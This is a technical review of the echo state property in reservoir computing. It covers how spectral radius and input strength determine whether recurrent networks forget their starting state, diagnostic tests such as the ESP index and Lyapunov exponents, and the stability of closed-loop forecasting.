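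In a structured reservoir, the spectral radius may not even describe typical differences. Bordenave and Chafaï discuss a matrix that corresponds to a chain of units, each passing its state to the next with weight 1. Its spectral radius is 0, yet one step of the linear network preserves almost the whole length of a typical difference, because only the last unit's entry is lost. Connecting the last unit back to the first with weight κ gives every eigenvalue the absolute value κ^(1/N). With 100 units and a κ of 0.001, this raises the spectral radius from 0 to 0.93 but barely changes what one step does to most differences.

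The theory relies on independent weights, and optimisation removes that independence. Adjusting the weights to improve a forecast may produce a matrix that random drawing almost never would, and the training error will not show whether the resulting network has a second pattern of activity. Yildiz and colleagues found their oscillating four-unit network by searching for one. In physical reservoirs, the couplings depend on the device and each element's response may differ from tanh, so a low failure rate among simulated random networks is not evidence about the device.

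## 2012 to 2013: how the input decides whether the network forgets

Random matrix theory supports the popular rule for spectral radii below one, but many working reservoirs have larger radii. Yildiz and colleagues wrote in 2012 that a spectral radius well above one works best in numerous applications. Jaeger's theorem rules out the echo state property for such a reservoir if zero is a permitted input, but the theorem does not describe how the reservoir behaves on a signal that is rarely near zero.

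Strong input pushes tanh units onto the flat parts of their curve, so a reservoir can forget its starting state under one signal but not another. Ceni and Gallicchio (2023), in *Edge of Stability Echo State Network*, conclude that the echo state property depends on both the reservoir and its input. They advise users to tune the spectral radius and the input scaling (a factor that multiplies all input weights) together, because a large enough input can offset a large spectral radius.

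### A spectral radius of two and a single destination

The example that Yildiz and colleagues give is a single unit with a weight of 2 and a constant input of 1:

x(n+1) = tanh(2x(n) + 1).

With zero input, this unit has two attracting states, near 0.96 and −0.96. With an input of 1, it has only one, near 0.995. A copy of the unit that starts at −1, the farthest starting point, moves through −0.76, −0.48, 0.04, 0.79 and 0.989 to 0.995. The update never changes the order of two copies, so every other copy stays between this one and the copy that started at 1. After six steps, all of them are within about 0.0001 of one another.

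The update is not a contraction, because its slope exceeds 1 everywhere between x = −0.94 and x = −0.06 and reaches 2 at x = −0.5. Two copies at −0.5 and −0.4 start 0.1 apart and are 0.197 apart after one step. Over the next three steps, the distance falls to 0.123, 0.005 and 0.0001. In Jaeger's 2001 example with inputs between 3 and 4, every step brought the copies closer. Here they converge because each step raises a negative state by at least 0.23, so no copy can stay in the range where the update increases distances.

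By calculation, a unit with a weight of 2 has a single attracting state only if its constant input has a magnitude above about 0.53. Below that, its final state depends on its initial state.

### The all-zero sequence

Suppose each input value is drawn uniformly at random from the range −2 to 2, so that its average absolute value is 1. Yildiz and colleagues expected almost every such sequence to make the reservoir forget its initial state, even for some spectral radii above one. The original definition of the echo state property cannot express this, because it describes the input only by its range. That range includes the all-zero sequence, which is enough to rule out the property at any spectral radius above one.

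Such a sequence will never occur in practice, yet the definition gives it the same weight as any other. The probability that even 20 successive inputs all lie within 0.01 of zero is about 1 in 10⁴⁶. Manjunath and Jaeger (2013), in *Echo State Property Linked to an Input*, describe the confusion that followed. Some researchers scaled the weights down to secure the formal property, and typically ended up with a poor scaling. Others violated the formal condition and reported that the network worked anyway because its input was strong, but they had no theory to support this.

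Yildiz and colleagues proposed a definition that treats the input as a random process. The network has the echo state property with respect to that process if, with probability one, the input history is compatible with only one present state. Input sequences that break the property no longer matter if their total probability is zero.

The unit with a weight of 2 satisfies this definition for inputs drawn independently and uniformly from −2 to 2. Runs of inputs above 1 bring its state close to 1 from any starting value, and runs below −1 bring it close to −1. Both kinds of run keep recurring, so the long-run average of the state does not depend on where the unit started. The copy that starts at 1 never falls below the copy that starts at −1, and both have the same long-run average, so they cannot remain a fixed distance apart.

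Unlike the original definition, the new one does not guarantee a single washout length. However long the washout, there is a tiny probability that the inputs stay close to zero throughout, and two copies of the network with states on opposite sides of zero would then still be far apart at the end. Convergence is certain in the long run, but the time it takes varies from one recording to the next.

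Later work applies the idea to probability distributions. *State-space systems as dynamic generative models* (2024) defines a stochastic echo state property relative to a chosen set of joint distributions of states and inputs. The restriction is necessary because some mathematically possible distributions make no physical sense, such as one in which the states depend only on future inputs.

### One input sequence at a time

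Yildiz and colleagues warned that their definition would be hard to analyse. Manjunath and Jaeger made progress by first defining the property for a single input sequence …, u(−1), u(0), u(1), … that extends infinitely into the past and future. A network has the echo state property with respect to this input if exactly one sequence of states obeys the update equation at every step. The original property holds for a range of inputs exactly when the new one holds for every input sequence in that range.

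At least one such state sequence always exists if the states are bounded. This can be shown by starting copies of the reservoir in every possible state at some past time and running them to the present, where they occupy a smaller set of states. Starting them earlier can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged. As the starting time recedes into the infinite past, the set shrinks to a limit that is never empty and contains exactly the states compatible with the input history. The network has the echo state property if this limit set contains a single state at every time.

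For the unit with a weight of 2, this set is a single point under a constant input of 1, but under zero input it is the whole interval from −0.96 to 0.96.

Manjunath and Jaeger also used the definition to prove a result that, by their own account, practitioners including Jaeger had taken for granted. If the input repeats every p steps and the network has the property for that input, the compatible state sequence also repeats every p steps. A network that has the property for a constant input therefore responds with a constant state. The 2012 two-unit network with all its signs reversed alternates between two states under zero input, so it must lack the property for that input.

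### All or nothing

Their main theorem is a zero-one law for input from a stationary ergodic source, meaning one whose statistics do not change over time and whose long-run averages are the same in almost every recording. For any given network and source of this kind, an input sequence gives the network the echo state property with probability either zero or one.

The proof assigns each time step a 0 if the input history up to then permits only one state, and a 1 if it permits several. Once only one state is possible, the same holds at every later step, because the update takes each state to a single next state. The number can therefore change from 1 to 0 but never back. If it is ever 1, it was 1 at all earlier times, so its average over the infinite past is 1; otherwise the average is 0. Since the source is ergodic, almost every sequence from it has the same average.

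In principle, then, one typical recording is enough to determine whether a network has the echo state property for almost all other recordings from the same source. If the network has the property for that recording, the probability that it lacks the property for a second one is zero.

The assumption that the source is ergodic is essential. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the input is always 0 or always 1. For the unit with a weight of 2, the property then holds with probability one half. Each recording is constant, but its average depends on the toss, so the source is not ergodic. A machine that runs in one of two modes for years could cause the same problem, because data from one mode do not show what happens in the other.

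Ortega and Rossmannek (2025) reached a similar conclusion without using probabilities. In *Stochastic dynamics learning with state-space systems*, they proved that, under mild conditions, all input sequences outside an exceptional set have the same number of compatible state sequences, and no input sequence has fewer. If any permitted input sequence allows only one state sequence, so does every input sequence outside the exceptional set. For the unit with a weight of 2 and inputs between −2 and 2, the constant input of 1 allows only one state sequence, so the all-zero input, which allows more than one, is an exception.

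"Exceptional" has a topological meaning here, however, and an exceptional set need not be improbable. Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* that the theorem can use a notion of closeness under which two sequences are close even if they differ enormously in the distant past and future. A non-exceptional sequence may therefore have a single state sequence only because of strong inputs a million steps ago. If the data always stay between −0.1 and 0.1, the theorem for the wider range does not guarantee a single state sequence.

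### How much input is enough

The zero-one law does not specify which of the two cases applies, so Manjunath and Jaeger derived a condition on the strength of the input. For each step n, let C(n) be the smallest absolute value, across units, of the external input after multiplication by the input weights. Let ‖W‖ be the largest singular value of W.

One step multiplies the distance between two copies by at most ‖W‖ times the steepest slope at which any unit is working. The proof assumes that the other units can cancel at most 1 of a unit's external input, so that each unit's total input is at least C − 1 in size. The slope of tanh at z is never more than 4e^(−2|z|), so the copies move closer if

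‖W‖ · 4e^(−2(C−1)) < 1, or equivalently C − (1 + ln 2) > ½ ln ‖W‖.

The input may vary, so the condition averages the left side over the past, counting every step with C below 2 as zero:

average of [C(n) − (1 + ln 2)] over the past > ½ ln ‖W‖.

Some steps may therefore stretch distances, as long as others shrink them enough to compensate. For an ergodic source, the average equals an expected value, and the same inequality is meant to ensure that the echo state property holds with probability one.

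With a norm of 3, the right side is 0.55. An input that always gives every unit at least 2.25 satisfies the condition, since 2.25 − 1.69 = 0.56. If the input is strong at only half the steps, it has to give every unit about 2.8 at those steps.

Few reservoirs receive input this large. If 100 input weights are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the smallest has a magnitude of about 0.01, so a scalar input would have to be around 200 just to reach the threshold of 2 in every unit. Manjunath and Jaeger acknowledged that input weights are usually small, which will often make the theorem unusable, and called their bounds "far from tight".

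The printed condition also has a more serious fault. States lie between −1 and 1, but the recurrent input W x can be much larger, so it can offset the external input by more than 1. For example, a single unit with a recurrent weight of 5 and a constant external input of 2.5 just satisfies the inequality, yet it has two attracting states, one near −0.984 and one near 1. In the negative state, the recurrent input is about −4.92, which outweighs the external 2.5.

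The case with a norm of 3 also fails, but showing this takes two units. In one example, the matrix has rows (1.9, −2.3) and (0, 0), its norm is 2.98, and both units receive an input of 2.25. Unit 2 settles at 0.978 and sends −2.249 to unit 1, which cancels almost all of unit 1's external input. Unit 1 is then driven almost entirely by its self-connection of 1.9, so it settles near 0.95 or −0.95, depending on where it started.

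Ceni and colleagues avoid this error in their theorem on large inputs by subtracting the largest recurrent input that any unit can receive. Their version also covers networks with feedback from the output. For a single unit, the subtraction replaces the 1 in the inequality with the size of the unit's weight. The table compares calculated values for the constant input that each version requires and the amount that is actually enough.

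| Weight of the unit | Enough in fact | Printed inequality | Corrected inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 2.04 | 3.04 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 2.24 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 3.03 | 2.50 | 6.50 |

The printed inequality requires a larger input than necessary for the two smaller weights, but too small an input for a weight of 5. The corrected version is always safe but requires a far larger input than the unit needs, and the excess is greater in large networks. In a Gaussian reservoir of 100 units with a norm of 3, and hence a spectral radius of about 1.5, the recurrent input to some unit could in principle reach about 14. Every unit would then need an external input of roughly 15, and with a smallest input weight of 0.01, the scalar input would have to be about 1,500.

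With several input channels, large values do not help the network forget if they cancel. A unit with input weights of 1 and −1 receives zero net input when both channels carry 1,000. The theorem of Ceni and colleagues therefore excludes inputs that nearly cancel in any unit. It confirms that strong enough input makes any tanh reservoir forget, provided that the input reaches every unit, but it does not give a practical threshold.

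### A quiet spell

A network that has the property for a given input may still not forget in every sense a user cares about. Suppose the input to the unit with a weight of 2 has always been either 3 or −3, in irregular order, and then falls to zero and stays there.

During the strong input, each step multiplies the distance between two copies of the unit by at most 0.84, as in Jaeger's example with inputs between 3 and 4. After an infinitely long past of such input, only one state is possible, and this remains true during the silence that follows. The unit therefore has the echo state property with respect to this input under the 2013 definition. Copies that converged before the silence also stay together during it.

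But the state they share still depends on the last strong input, even though it no longer depends on their starting states. If that input was 3, the unit settles near 0.96, and if it was −3, it settles near −0.96. The sign of that input still determines the state after any number of zero inputs. Weak inputs, between −0.5 and 0.5, don't erase this effect either, because they can never push the unit across zero.

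Two copies that start during the silence, one at 0.01 and the other at −0.01, settle at opposite ends, so at most one of them agrees with the copies that have been running all along. If an engineer restarts the network while the signal is quiet, even a long washout won't erase the effect of the starting state until a strong input arrives.

Ceni and colleagues discuss a more extreme case, adapted from the mathematical literature. The input multiplies the state instead of being added to it:

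x(n+1) = tanh(u(n) x(n) / (1 + |x(n)|)).

The input is 1/1.5 at all negative times and 1.5 from time zero onwards. The only state sequence compatible with this input is zero throughout, so the property holds. From time zero, however, the zero state repels nearby states, and any copy of the network that is not exactly at zero moves to about 0.41 or −0.41. A real network would therefore almost never produce the only response that fits the definition. To exclude such cases, Ceni and colleagues require a response to attract nearby states uniformly over time, regardless of when the copies start.

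Ortega and Rossmannek explain this behaviour by noting that after many steps at 1.5, the input is, for the network, almost the same as one that has always been 1.5. That constant input permits three constant state sequences, at zero and at the two outer values, and the copies approach or stay at these states.

The quiet spell shows the difference between what *Echoes of the Past* (Ortega and Rossmannek, 2025) calls state forgetting and input forgetting. In state forgetting, copies of the network with different starting states converge under the same input. In input forgetting, differences between old inputs lose their effect once the recent inputs agree. The paper shows that if the echo state property holds for every input sequence in a closed and bounded range, and the states are also bounded, both kinds of forgetting follow, with one rate for all inputs. This result does not cover the quiet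 spell, because its input range contains zero and the all-zero sequence breaks the property.

Copies can also converge without the echo state property. Ortega and Rossmannek construct a system whose states lie on a circle, labelled from 0 to 1 with the two ends joined. The input has no effect, and each step squares the label. A copy at 0.9 moves to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03, and every other copy also approaches 0, so any two copies converge. Tracing the states backwards from 0.5 gives 0.71, 0.84, 0.92 and so on, which is a valid history. Every point on the circle has such a history, so the past input does not determine the present state. Copies that start just below 1 can take arbitrarily long to move away, so no single washout length works for all of them. This is an example of the gap that Strauss found in Jaeger's original definition.

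State forgetting matters most to someone running a network, because every real run starts at a definite time from a more or less arbitrary state. The single-input definition instead assumes an infinite past. It guarantees that copies of the network started long enough ago agree today, but not that copies started today will eventually agree.

### Short tests and chaos

The same problem affects a common experiment. Researchers drive a network twice with the same input, disturb its state slightly in one run, and measure how quickly the two runs separate. If the distance grows exponentially, they call the network chaotic. Manjunath and Jaeger considered this procedure dubious.

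Their main objection is that the input changes how strongly the network stretches or shrinks differences from step to step, so a disturbance may grow during one part of the input and die out during the next. Growth in a short test is "only a temporally local finding" and can neither establish nor exclude chaos. In the unit that obeys tanh(2x + 1), for example, the distance between the copies at −0.5 and −0.4 almost doubles in the first step, but after four steps it is a thousandth of its original size, and every copy ends in the same constant state. A short test can just as easily mislead in the opposite direction. A test during strong input would show that the unit with a weight of 2 forgets quickly, but not what happens to a copy that starts in a quiet spell.

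A second objection is to the word "chaos", which mathematicians defined as a long-run property of systems without a varying input. A driven network may behave in a complicated way simply because its input is complicated. Manjunath and Jaeger concluded that any claim of chaos must be about the network and its input together, and must account for the input's complexity.

In 2025, Ortega and Rossmannek went further and inferred from their theorem on exceptional inputs that reservoirs generate no chaos of their own and that all of it comes from the input. The theorem does not support a conclusion that strong, because it describes how the whole set of compatible state sequences changes when the input changes, and that set can change smoothly even if the motion within it is chaotic. In the IBM search of 2006, a minority of the failing four-unit networks looked chaotic even without input.

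Some users raised the spectral radius until the network lost the echo state property and then lowered it slightly, because earlier studies had reported the best performance at the "edge of chaos". Yildiz and colleagues called this the inverse of the usual fallacy. The earlier studies used binary units, whose performance is much more sensitive to scaling than that of tanh units. Yildiz and colleagues preferred the term "edge of stability", because a reservoir that loses the property usually begins to oscillate instead of becoming chaotic. They found no general benefit in operating there. For example, switching circuits that must lock quickly into a stable state work best with a spectral radius far below one. Manjunath and Jaeger noted that some users looked for the edge with zero input. This method does not locate the edge for the signal that the network will receive.

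## 2014 to 2026: testing the property on the data a network will see

The most direct way to test whether a reservoir forgets its starting state under a particular signal is to start several copies with the same weights in different states, feed them all that signal, and measure how far apart their states remain. This replica test requires no theory about the weight matrix and works for any activation function. *Attractor reconstruction with reservoir computers* (Hart, 2024) describes it as the auxiliary system approach, the name used in physics. Physicists use it to detect generalized synchronization, in which the state of a driven system becomes a function of the state of the system driving it.

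### An index of the remaining distance

Gallicchio (2019), in *Chasing the Echo State Property*, turned the replica test into a single number, the ESP index (for "echo state property"). The calculation for one reservoir and one data series has four steps:

1. Start the reservoir in the all-zero state, run it on the first 1,000 steps of the data, and record its states.
2. Start it again in a random state and run it on the same data.
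3. Discard the first 500 steps and average the distance between the two runs over the other 500.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 50 random starts and average the results.

An index of zero means that all the copies converged. Gallicchio used reservoirs of 100 fully connected tanh units, with spectral radii from 0.1 to 4 in steps of 0.1 and input scalings from 1 to 30 in steps of 1. Each of the 1,200 settings had 20 random networks, for a total of 24,000 reservoirs per data series. One series was the intensity of a chaotic infrared laser, and the other was the monthly sunspot number since 1749. Gallicchio also trained readouts to predict the next value of each series.

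On both series, reservoirs forgot their starting states at many settings with a spectral radius well above one, and stronger input raised the largest radius at which they did so. Prediction error was low inside this region and rose steeply near its sharp border. Basterrech had inferred the border of stability from accuracy alone, but Gallicchio measured both stability and accuracy, providing much better evidence that they are linked. Gallicchio concluded that common practice neglects a large share of the good reservoirs.

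But the averaging can hide rare failures. Suppose one of the 50 random starts leads to a different response in one of the 20 networks at some setting. The average over starts and networks is then only a thousandth of the distance between the two responses, which would be too small to see on Gallicchio's plots. The maximum distance over all starts would be a stricter measure. An index slightly above zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean that a second response exists or that the copies are still converging after 500 steps.

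### The conditional Lyapunov exponent

A second test measures how quickly two nearby copies converge. If ξ(n) is a very small difference between their states, then

ξ(n+1) = S(n) W ξ(n),

where the diagonal matrix S(n) holds the slope of tanh for each unit. These slopes are easy to obtain, because the slope for unit i is 1 − x_i(n+1)². The conditional Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which the difference grows or shrinks,

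λ = (1/T) ln(‖ξ(T)‖ / ‖ξ(0)‖) for large T.

"Conditional" means that the rate, λ, depends on the input. To compute λ, one starts with a random vector of length 1, multiplies it by W and then by the slopes, records the logarithm of the new length, and rescales the vector to length 1. Repeating this at each time step in the data and averaging the logarithms gives λ. A negative value means that nearby copies converge.

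If there is no input and all units are at zero, every slope is 1 and λ is the logarithm of the spectral radius. Input changes the slopes. The single unit with a weight of 2 has an exponent of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 at zero, so nearby copies separate. With a constant input of 1, the unit settles at about 0.995, where the slope is about 0.01. The exponent there is about −3.9, so each step reduces a small difference to about 2% of its size.

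The exponent also helps in choosing a washout. *A Systematic Exploration of Reservoir Computing for Forecasting Complex Spatiotemporal Dynamics* (2022) links the time a reservoir needs to synchronize with its input directly to the magnitude of these exponents. Reducing a small difference by a factor of 1,000 takes about 6.9/|λ| steps, or 69 steps for an exponent of −0.1 and 690 for −0.01.

According to Abbajee and colleagues, this is now the most common diagnostic for the echo state property. In *Slow-spectrum preshaping for reservoir computing* (2026), for example, the largest exponent was negative in all 20 networks for each configuration, across five initial spectral radii, which the paper takes as confirmation of generalized synchronization. *Reservoir Computing with Generalized Readout based on Generalized Synchronization* (2024) equates the echo state property with the convergence of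 copies started from arbitrary states, and holds that the exponent can characterize this convergence.

But the exponent measures only whether very small differences around one run grow or shrink. In the two-unit counterexample of 2012, it is about −0.023 at the zero state and about −0.12 at each of the two outer resting states. Every run that settles in one of these states has a negative exponent, yet the network lacks the echo state property. Gallicchio's index would reveal the failure, because the reference run stays at zero while about 92% of random starts lead to other states.

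A replica test can also miss the second response if the copies start close together. In *Using Echo-State Networks to Reproduce Rare Events in Chaotic Systems* (2025), one reservoir starts at zero and the other at a standard normal vector multiplied by ε. If ε were 0.01, the second copy of the two-unit network would almost certainly start in the narrow band that leads to zero, and the network would pass the test.

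Computing the exponent from several distant starts is more informative. *Deep Time-Delay Reservoir Computing* (2020) gives exponents from two different starting conditions for a range of settings in which the reservoir without input has two stable states. If the long-run values differ, there is more than one response. There can also be more than one when the values are equal, as in the 2012 network, whose two outer states are mirror images and have the same exponent.

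### When local convergence is enough

Wainrib and Galtier defined local convergence as a separate property, the local echo state property. A network has this property for an input if the effect of any sufficiently small disturbance to its state dies out, whenever the disturbance occurs. The network may have several stable responses to that input.

They argued that this is enough for most applications. The one danger they saw was that the network might learn on one response and predict on another. The network should still be on the response it learned if prediction begins immediately after training, without a restart, but it may not be if the user restarts it in a random state.

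This argument also requires that no later input be strong enough to move the network to another response. In the two-unit network, a single input pulse of 0.5 to unit 2 is strong enough. It raises that unit to 0.46, far outside the band that leads to zero, and the network settles in an outer resting state and stays there after the pulse ends.

To test the local property without simulating the network, Wainrib and Galtier used their mean-field calculation for large random reservoirs. It tracks γ², the variance of the unit states, instead of the states themselves. Let σ be the spectral radius in the limit of large networks, and m² the variance of the input weights. For units without leakage, each step uses three formulas:

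a² = σ²γ² + m²u²

next γ² = (2/π) arcsin(πa² / (2 + πa²))

growth factor = σ² / √(1 + πa²)

Here a² is the variance of the total input to the units. The formulas replace tanh with the error function, a similar S-shaped curve for which the averages have exact expressions. The growth factor applies to the squared distance between nearby copies, so the threshold is 1. Wainrib and Galtier call the geometric mean of these factors over the data a Lyapunov exponent, but the exponent defined above is half the logarithm of that mean.

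When σ is 1.5 and m is 1, γ² settles at about 0.40 without input and the growth factor is 1.15, so small differences grow. With an input of size 1 at every step, γ² settles at about 0.57 and the factor falls to 0.79, so small differences shrink.

Wainrib and Galtier compared this calculation with the accuracy of a 2,000-unit reservoir that predicted the next value of a Mackey-Glass series, a standard chaotic series generated by an equation with a time delay. The calculated factor reached 1 at a σ of about 1.57, and the prediction error jumped at almost the same σ. They then varied the delay from 10 to 22, using 100-unit reservoirs. Longer delays lowered both the σ at which the factor reached 1 and the σ at which accuracy deteriorated.

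This agreement is impressive for a calculation that never uses the actual weights. For the same reason, it can't detect an unusual weight matrix.

### Counting the stable responses

To describe networks with more than one response, Ceni and colleagues introduced the echo index, which is the number of stable responses a network has to a given input sequence. Each response must attract all nearby states at a rate that does not depend on the starting time. Together, the responses must attract all starting states except a set of zero volume, and they must stay at least some fixed distance apart. Under zero input, the two-unit network of 2012 has an echo index of 3. The index is undefined in some cases, such as when the lasting activity is chaotic.

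An index of 1 is slightly weaker than the echo state property for that input, because it allows some starting states to lead elsewhere, provided that a random start has zero probability of being one of them. This difference doesn't matter for most users.

Their simplest example is a single unit with a weight of 1.01,

x(n+1) = tanh(1.01x(n) + w u(n+1)),

where each input u is drawn at random from the range −1 to 1. Without input, the unit has stable states at about 0.17 and −0.17. Ceni and colleagues ran ten copies from different starts at three input strengths. At a w of 0.0006, the copies settled into two separate responses. At 0.01, they merged into one response that switched between the neighbourhoods of the two former resting states, and at 0.05 they merged into one that wandered around zero. The theoretical limit for two responses under every such input is a w of about 0.0007.

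By their own definition, however, the index is not 1 in the last two cases if the random input continues forever. Such an input almost certainly contains arbitrarily long quiet stretches, during which copies on opposite sides of zero stay apart, so no single rate of convergence holds for all starting times. The simulations show only that the copies merged during those runs.

More than one response can also be useful. Ceni and colleagues trained a 500-unit network, with feedback from its output, to pass on one of two signals depending on whether the last brief control pulse had meant "on" or "off". When they removed the pulses and started 100 copies in random states, every copy settled into one of two responses, one for each setting. The network could not do the task with only one response, because it has to remember each pulse until the next one arrives.

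### A sweep over unusual activation functions

The replica test also applies to activation functions that the usual theorems do not cover. In *Fractal and Chaotic Activation Functions in Echo State Networks*, Chipera, Du and Tsapara (2025) reported testing 36,610 reservoir configurations with ten activation functions, including tanh. Each trial ran two copies of a reservoir, one starting from the zero state and the other from a random state, and counted them as converged if the distance between their states fell below 0.1 within 200 steps.

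The Cantor function is continuous and rises from 0 to 1, although it is flat almost everywhere. Reservoirs with this activation showed behavior consistent with the echo state property up to a spectral radius of about 10, compared with about 2 for tanh at the same leak rate. Even at a radius of 100, 50–60% of the trials converged. In reservoirs of 2,000 units with a radius of 0.95, convergence took an average of 6.1 steps with the Cantor function and 15.6 with tanh.

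Much of this advantage may come from a gentler slope rather than the fractal shape. Chipera and colleagues first passed each unit's total input through the logistic function, which is much less steep than tanh. A spectral radius of 10 for plain logistic units corresponds to 2.5 for tanh units, which is not far above the limit they found for tanh. They did not test plain logistic units, so the sweep cannot separate the effect of the staircase from that of the slope.

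Fast convergence can also mean that the reservoir retains little information. The widest step of the staircase gives an output of exactly 1/2 for every total input between −0.69 and 0.69, so a unit in that range loses all information about its input and its past. Chipera and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet shown the functions to be useful on real tasks.

Runs could also count as converged without ending below the threshold of 0.1. For one of the other activations, at 1,000 units, the runs counted as converged had a mean final distance of 0.18. Apparently a trial passed as soon as the copies had come close once, even if they moved apart again. It is also unclear what the total of 36,610 covers. The abstract describes sweeps over many parameters, but according to a figure caption, all the configurations had a spectral radius of 0.95 and the same leak rate.

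Chipera and colleagues also misdescribed the 2012 result of Yildiz and colleagues. They wrote that input distributions of zero probability can break the echo state property even when the spectral radius is below one, and they used this to justify testing only on ordinary random inputs. The 2012 counterexamples with a radius below one lose the property under zero input, because of their weights. The argument about improbable input sequences concerned radii above one. A reservoir with badly chosen weights can therefore fail on a signal that goes quiet for a while, and such signals are common.

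### Starts, steps and data

Passing a replica test is stronger evidence when the test uses more starting states. If a second response attracts 8% of all starting states, 50 random starts miss it only 1.5% of the time. If it attracts 1%, they miss it 61% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it requires about 300 starts. Two starts are enough if a tanh reservoir has no negative internal weights, one with all units at −1 and the other with all units at 1. The update then preserves order, so every other copy stays between these two, and if they converge, all copies converge on that data.

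The length of the run also matters. Ceni and colleagues studied a network of two leaky units whose input switched at random between two values, and proved that it always had two stable responses. They started two copies only 10⁻¹¹ apart, on opposite sides of the boundary between the starting states that lead to each response. The copies stayed together for about 230 steps before going to different responses, so a 200-step test would have found no difference between them.

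The result may also not hold for other data, even data made up of the same values. Ashwin and Ceni (2023), in *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions*, found that at intermediate input strengths, the echo index can depend on how long each input value lasts. For example, the unit with a weight of 2 has only one stable response to a constant input of 0.6, and only one to a constant input of −0.6. If the input switches between these values every 20 steps, all copies merge. But if it switches at every step, a copy that starts at 0.9 stays positive and one that starts at −0.9 stays negative. Both have a conditional Lyapunov exponent of about −1.7, which suggests very fast forgetting even though they never merge.

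Ashwin and Ceni also constructed a more extreme example that is not a neural network. Its two update rules each have a single attracting state, but alternating between them produces infinitely many. Testing a system on each constant input separately is therefore not enough to predict its behaviour when the input changes.

In his sunspot experiment, Gallicchio computed the index on the first 1,000 months of data, which end in 1832, but tested the predictions on the months from 1999 onwards. He also started all the copies of the network in January 1749, and copies started during a quiet stretch may behave differently. A network that may have to restart at any time needs to be tested with copies started at many points in the recording, including the quietest.

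## 2001 to 2026: what the property does and does not secure in forecasting

If a reservoir has the echo state property, the same data lead to the same state after a long enough washout, whatever the starting state, and therefore to the same forecast. This makes forecasts reproducible but not necessarily accurate. For example, a reservoir whose internal weights are all zero has the property for every input, because its state depends only on the latest input. It therefore can't accurately forecast a series whose next value also depends on older values.

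A real washout is finite, so it leaves a small difference between two copies of the network. New measurements keep shrinking that difference in driven operation, but closed-loop operation has none. If the network is a good model of a chaotic system, the difference should then grow, because small differences grow exponentially in the system itself. The logistic map, which turns a number x into 3.91x(1 − x), multiplies small differences by about 1.6 per step on average. If two copies begin a closed-loop forecast of this map with predictions that differ by 0.000001, their forecasts stay within 0.1 of each other for about 23 steps. In one reservoir that Abbajee and colleagues drove with this map, each step shrank a small difference to about 53% of its size, so each extra step of washout should keep the forecasts within 0.1 of each other for about 1.3 more steps, until rounding errors set a limit.

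### The closed loop is a different network

With a linear readout, the closed-loop network receives W_out x(n) where the driven network would receive a measurement. Its update is

x(n+1) = tanh((W + W_in W_out) x(n)).

Training does not change W, but it sets W_out and so changes the matrix that acts on the state. The spectral radius of W therefore no longer determines even whether the zero state is stable. Neither does the largest singular value of W or diagonal Schur stability, because all three conditions apply only when the input comes from outside the network.

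A single unit can have the echo state property when driven by input and still depend on its starting state in closed loop. With an internal weight of 0.5 and an input weight of 1, a tanh unit at least halves the distance between any two states at each step, whatever the input, so it has the echo state property. When it is trained on a series that always equals 1.436, its state settles at 0.9575, and a readout weight of 1.5 makes the prediction exactly right. In closed loop, the weight on the state becomes 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and the update is tanh(2x), Jaeger's 2001 example of a unit that, without input, still depends on its starting state. The closed loop settles on predicting 1.436 if it starts from a positive state, but on −1.436, a value that never occurred in the data, if it starts from a negative one.

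A reservoir needs opposite properties in driven and closed-loop operation. When it is driven, the influence of its past state should fade, because the input data indicate the system's current state. In closed loop, the reservoir state is the only record of the forecast's current position. If the largest singular value of W + W_in W_out were below one, every closed-loop run would converge to the zero state, and the network's predictions would converge to zero. To reproduce the behavior of a chaotic system, the closed loop must let differences between reservoir states grow when they correspond to differences in the system's state, while all other differences should die out.

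### Jaeger's trials with noise

In Jaeger's 2001 report, the melody network's first training run reached a mean squared error of about 2 × 10⁻³¹, which is zero to machine precision. When the network was then run on its own output, it repeated the melody correctly for a while before drifting into an unrelated pattern.

The melody repeats every 48 steps, so the driven network visited only 48 different states, while the regression had 400 weights to fit. Many sets of weights fitted the data perfectly, and nothing in the training favoured a set that corrects small deviations. Jaeger fixed this by adding random noise of up to 0.001 to the melody as it entered the network during training. The weights then had to produce the right next note from slightly wrong states too. The training error rose to about 10⁻⁹, but the network now settled back into the melody after an imprecise start. Jaeger could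 not rigorously explain why the noise helped.

He found the same effect with the Mackey-Glass series, which is mildly chaotic when the delay in its equation is 17 and more strongly chaotic when it is 30. He used the 400-unit reservoir with leaky units and an effective spectral radius of about 0.95. At a delay of 30, with 3,000 steps of training data, he added noise of up to 0.00001 to the units. Models trained with less noise typically left the attractor (the set of states the true system keeps to in the long run) after about 100 steps and ended in a constant value or an oscillation. With more noise, the models generally returned to the attractor from more starting states, but their predictions were less precise.

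At a delay of 17, the same reservoir with the same settings needed no noise. After training on 3,000 steps, its error 84 steps ahead was about 0.03% of the standard deviation of the series, compared with 11% at a delay of 30. The spectral radius was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

The usual measure of quality for this series was the 84-step error. Jaeger's unstable models typically failed only after about 100 steps, so a forecaster who checked only that error could have accepted one of them.

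### One reservoir, two input strengths

*Attractor Reconstruction by Machine Learning* (Lu, Hunt and Ott, 2018) explained how a model can forecast well and later fail. Once a driven reservoir has forgotten its initial state, its current state is a function of the driving system's state. As the system moves around its attractor, the reservoir moves around a copy of that attractor in its own, much larger space. If the readout were exact everywhere on this copy, the closed loop would stay on it and reproduce the system indefinitely.

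A trained readout is never exact, so its errors push the state slightly off the copy. Whether the state returns depends on how the readout behaves nearby, where the regression had little or no data. Lu and colleagues measured this with the transverse Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which small deviations from the copy grow or shrink in closed loop. The conditional exponent, which describes driven operation, can be negative while the transverse exponent is positive.

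According to Lu and colleagues, a good short-term forecast requires the driven reservoir to synchronize with the system, its state to retain enough information to recover the measurements, and the regression to find an accurate readout. Reproducing the system's long-term behaviour also requires the copy of the attractor to be stable in closed loop. They called the echo state property "desirable (though not strictly necessary)". The property helps with synchronization but does not guarantee closed-loop stability.

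The experiment used the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model with three variables, and a reservoir of 2,000 units with a spectral radius of 0.9. The same reservoir was trained twice on the same data, with its input weights scaled by 0.012 the first time and by 0.014 the second. Both closed loops followed the true system for about 10 time units, long enough for a small error to grow by a factor of several thousand. After that, the loop with the 0.014 scaling continued to behave like the Lorenz system, while the one with the 0.012 scaling settled into a regular cycle that is not on the Lorenz attractor.

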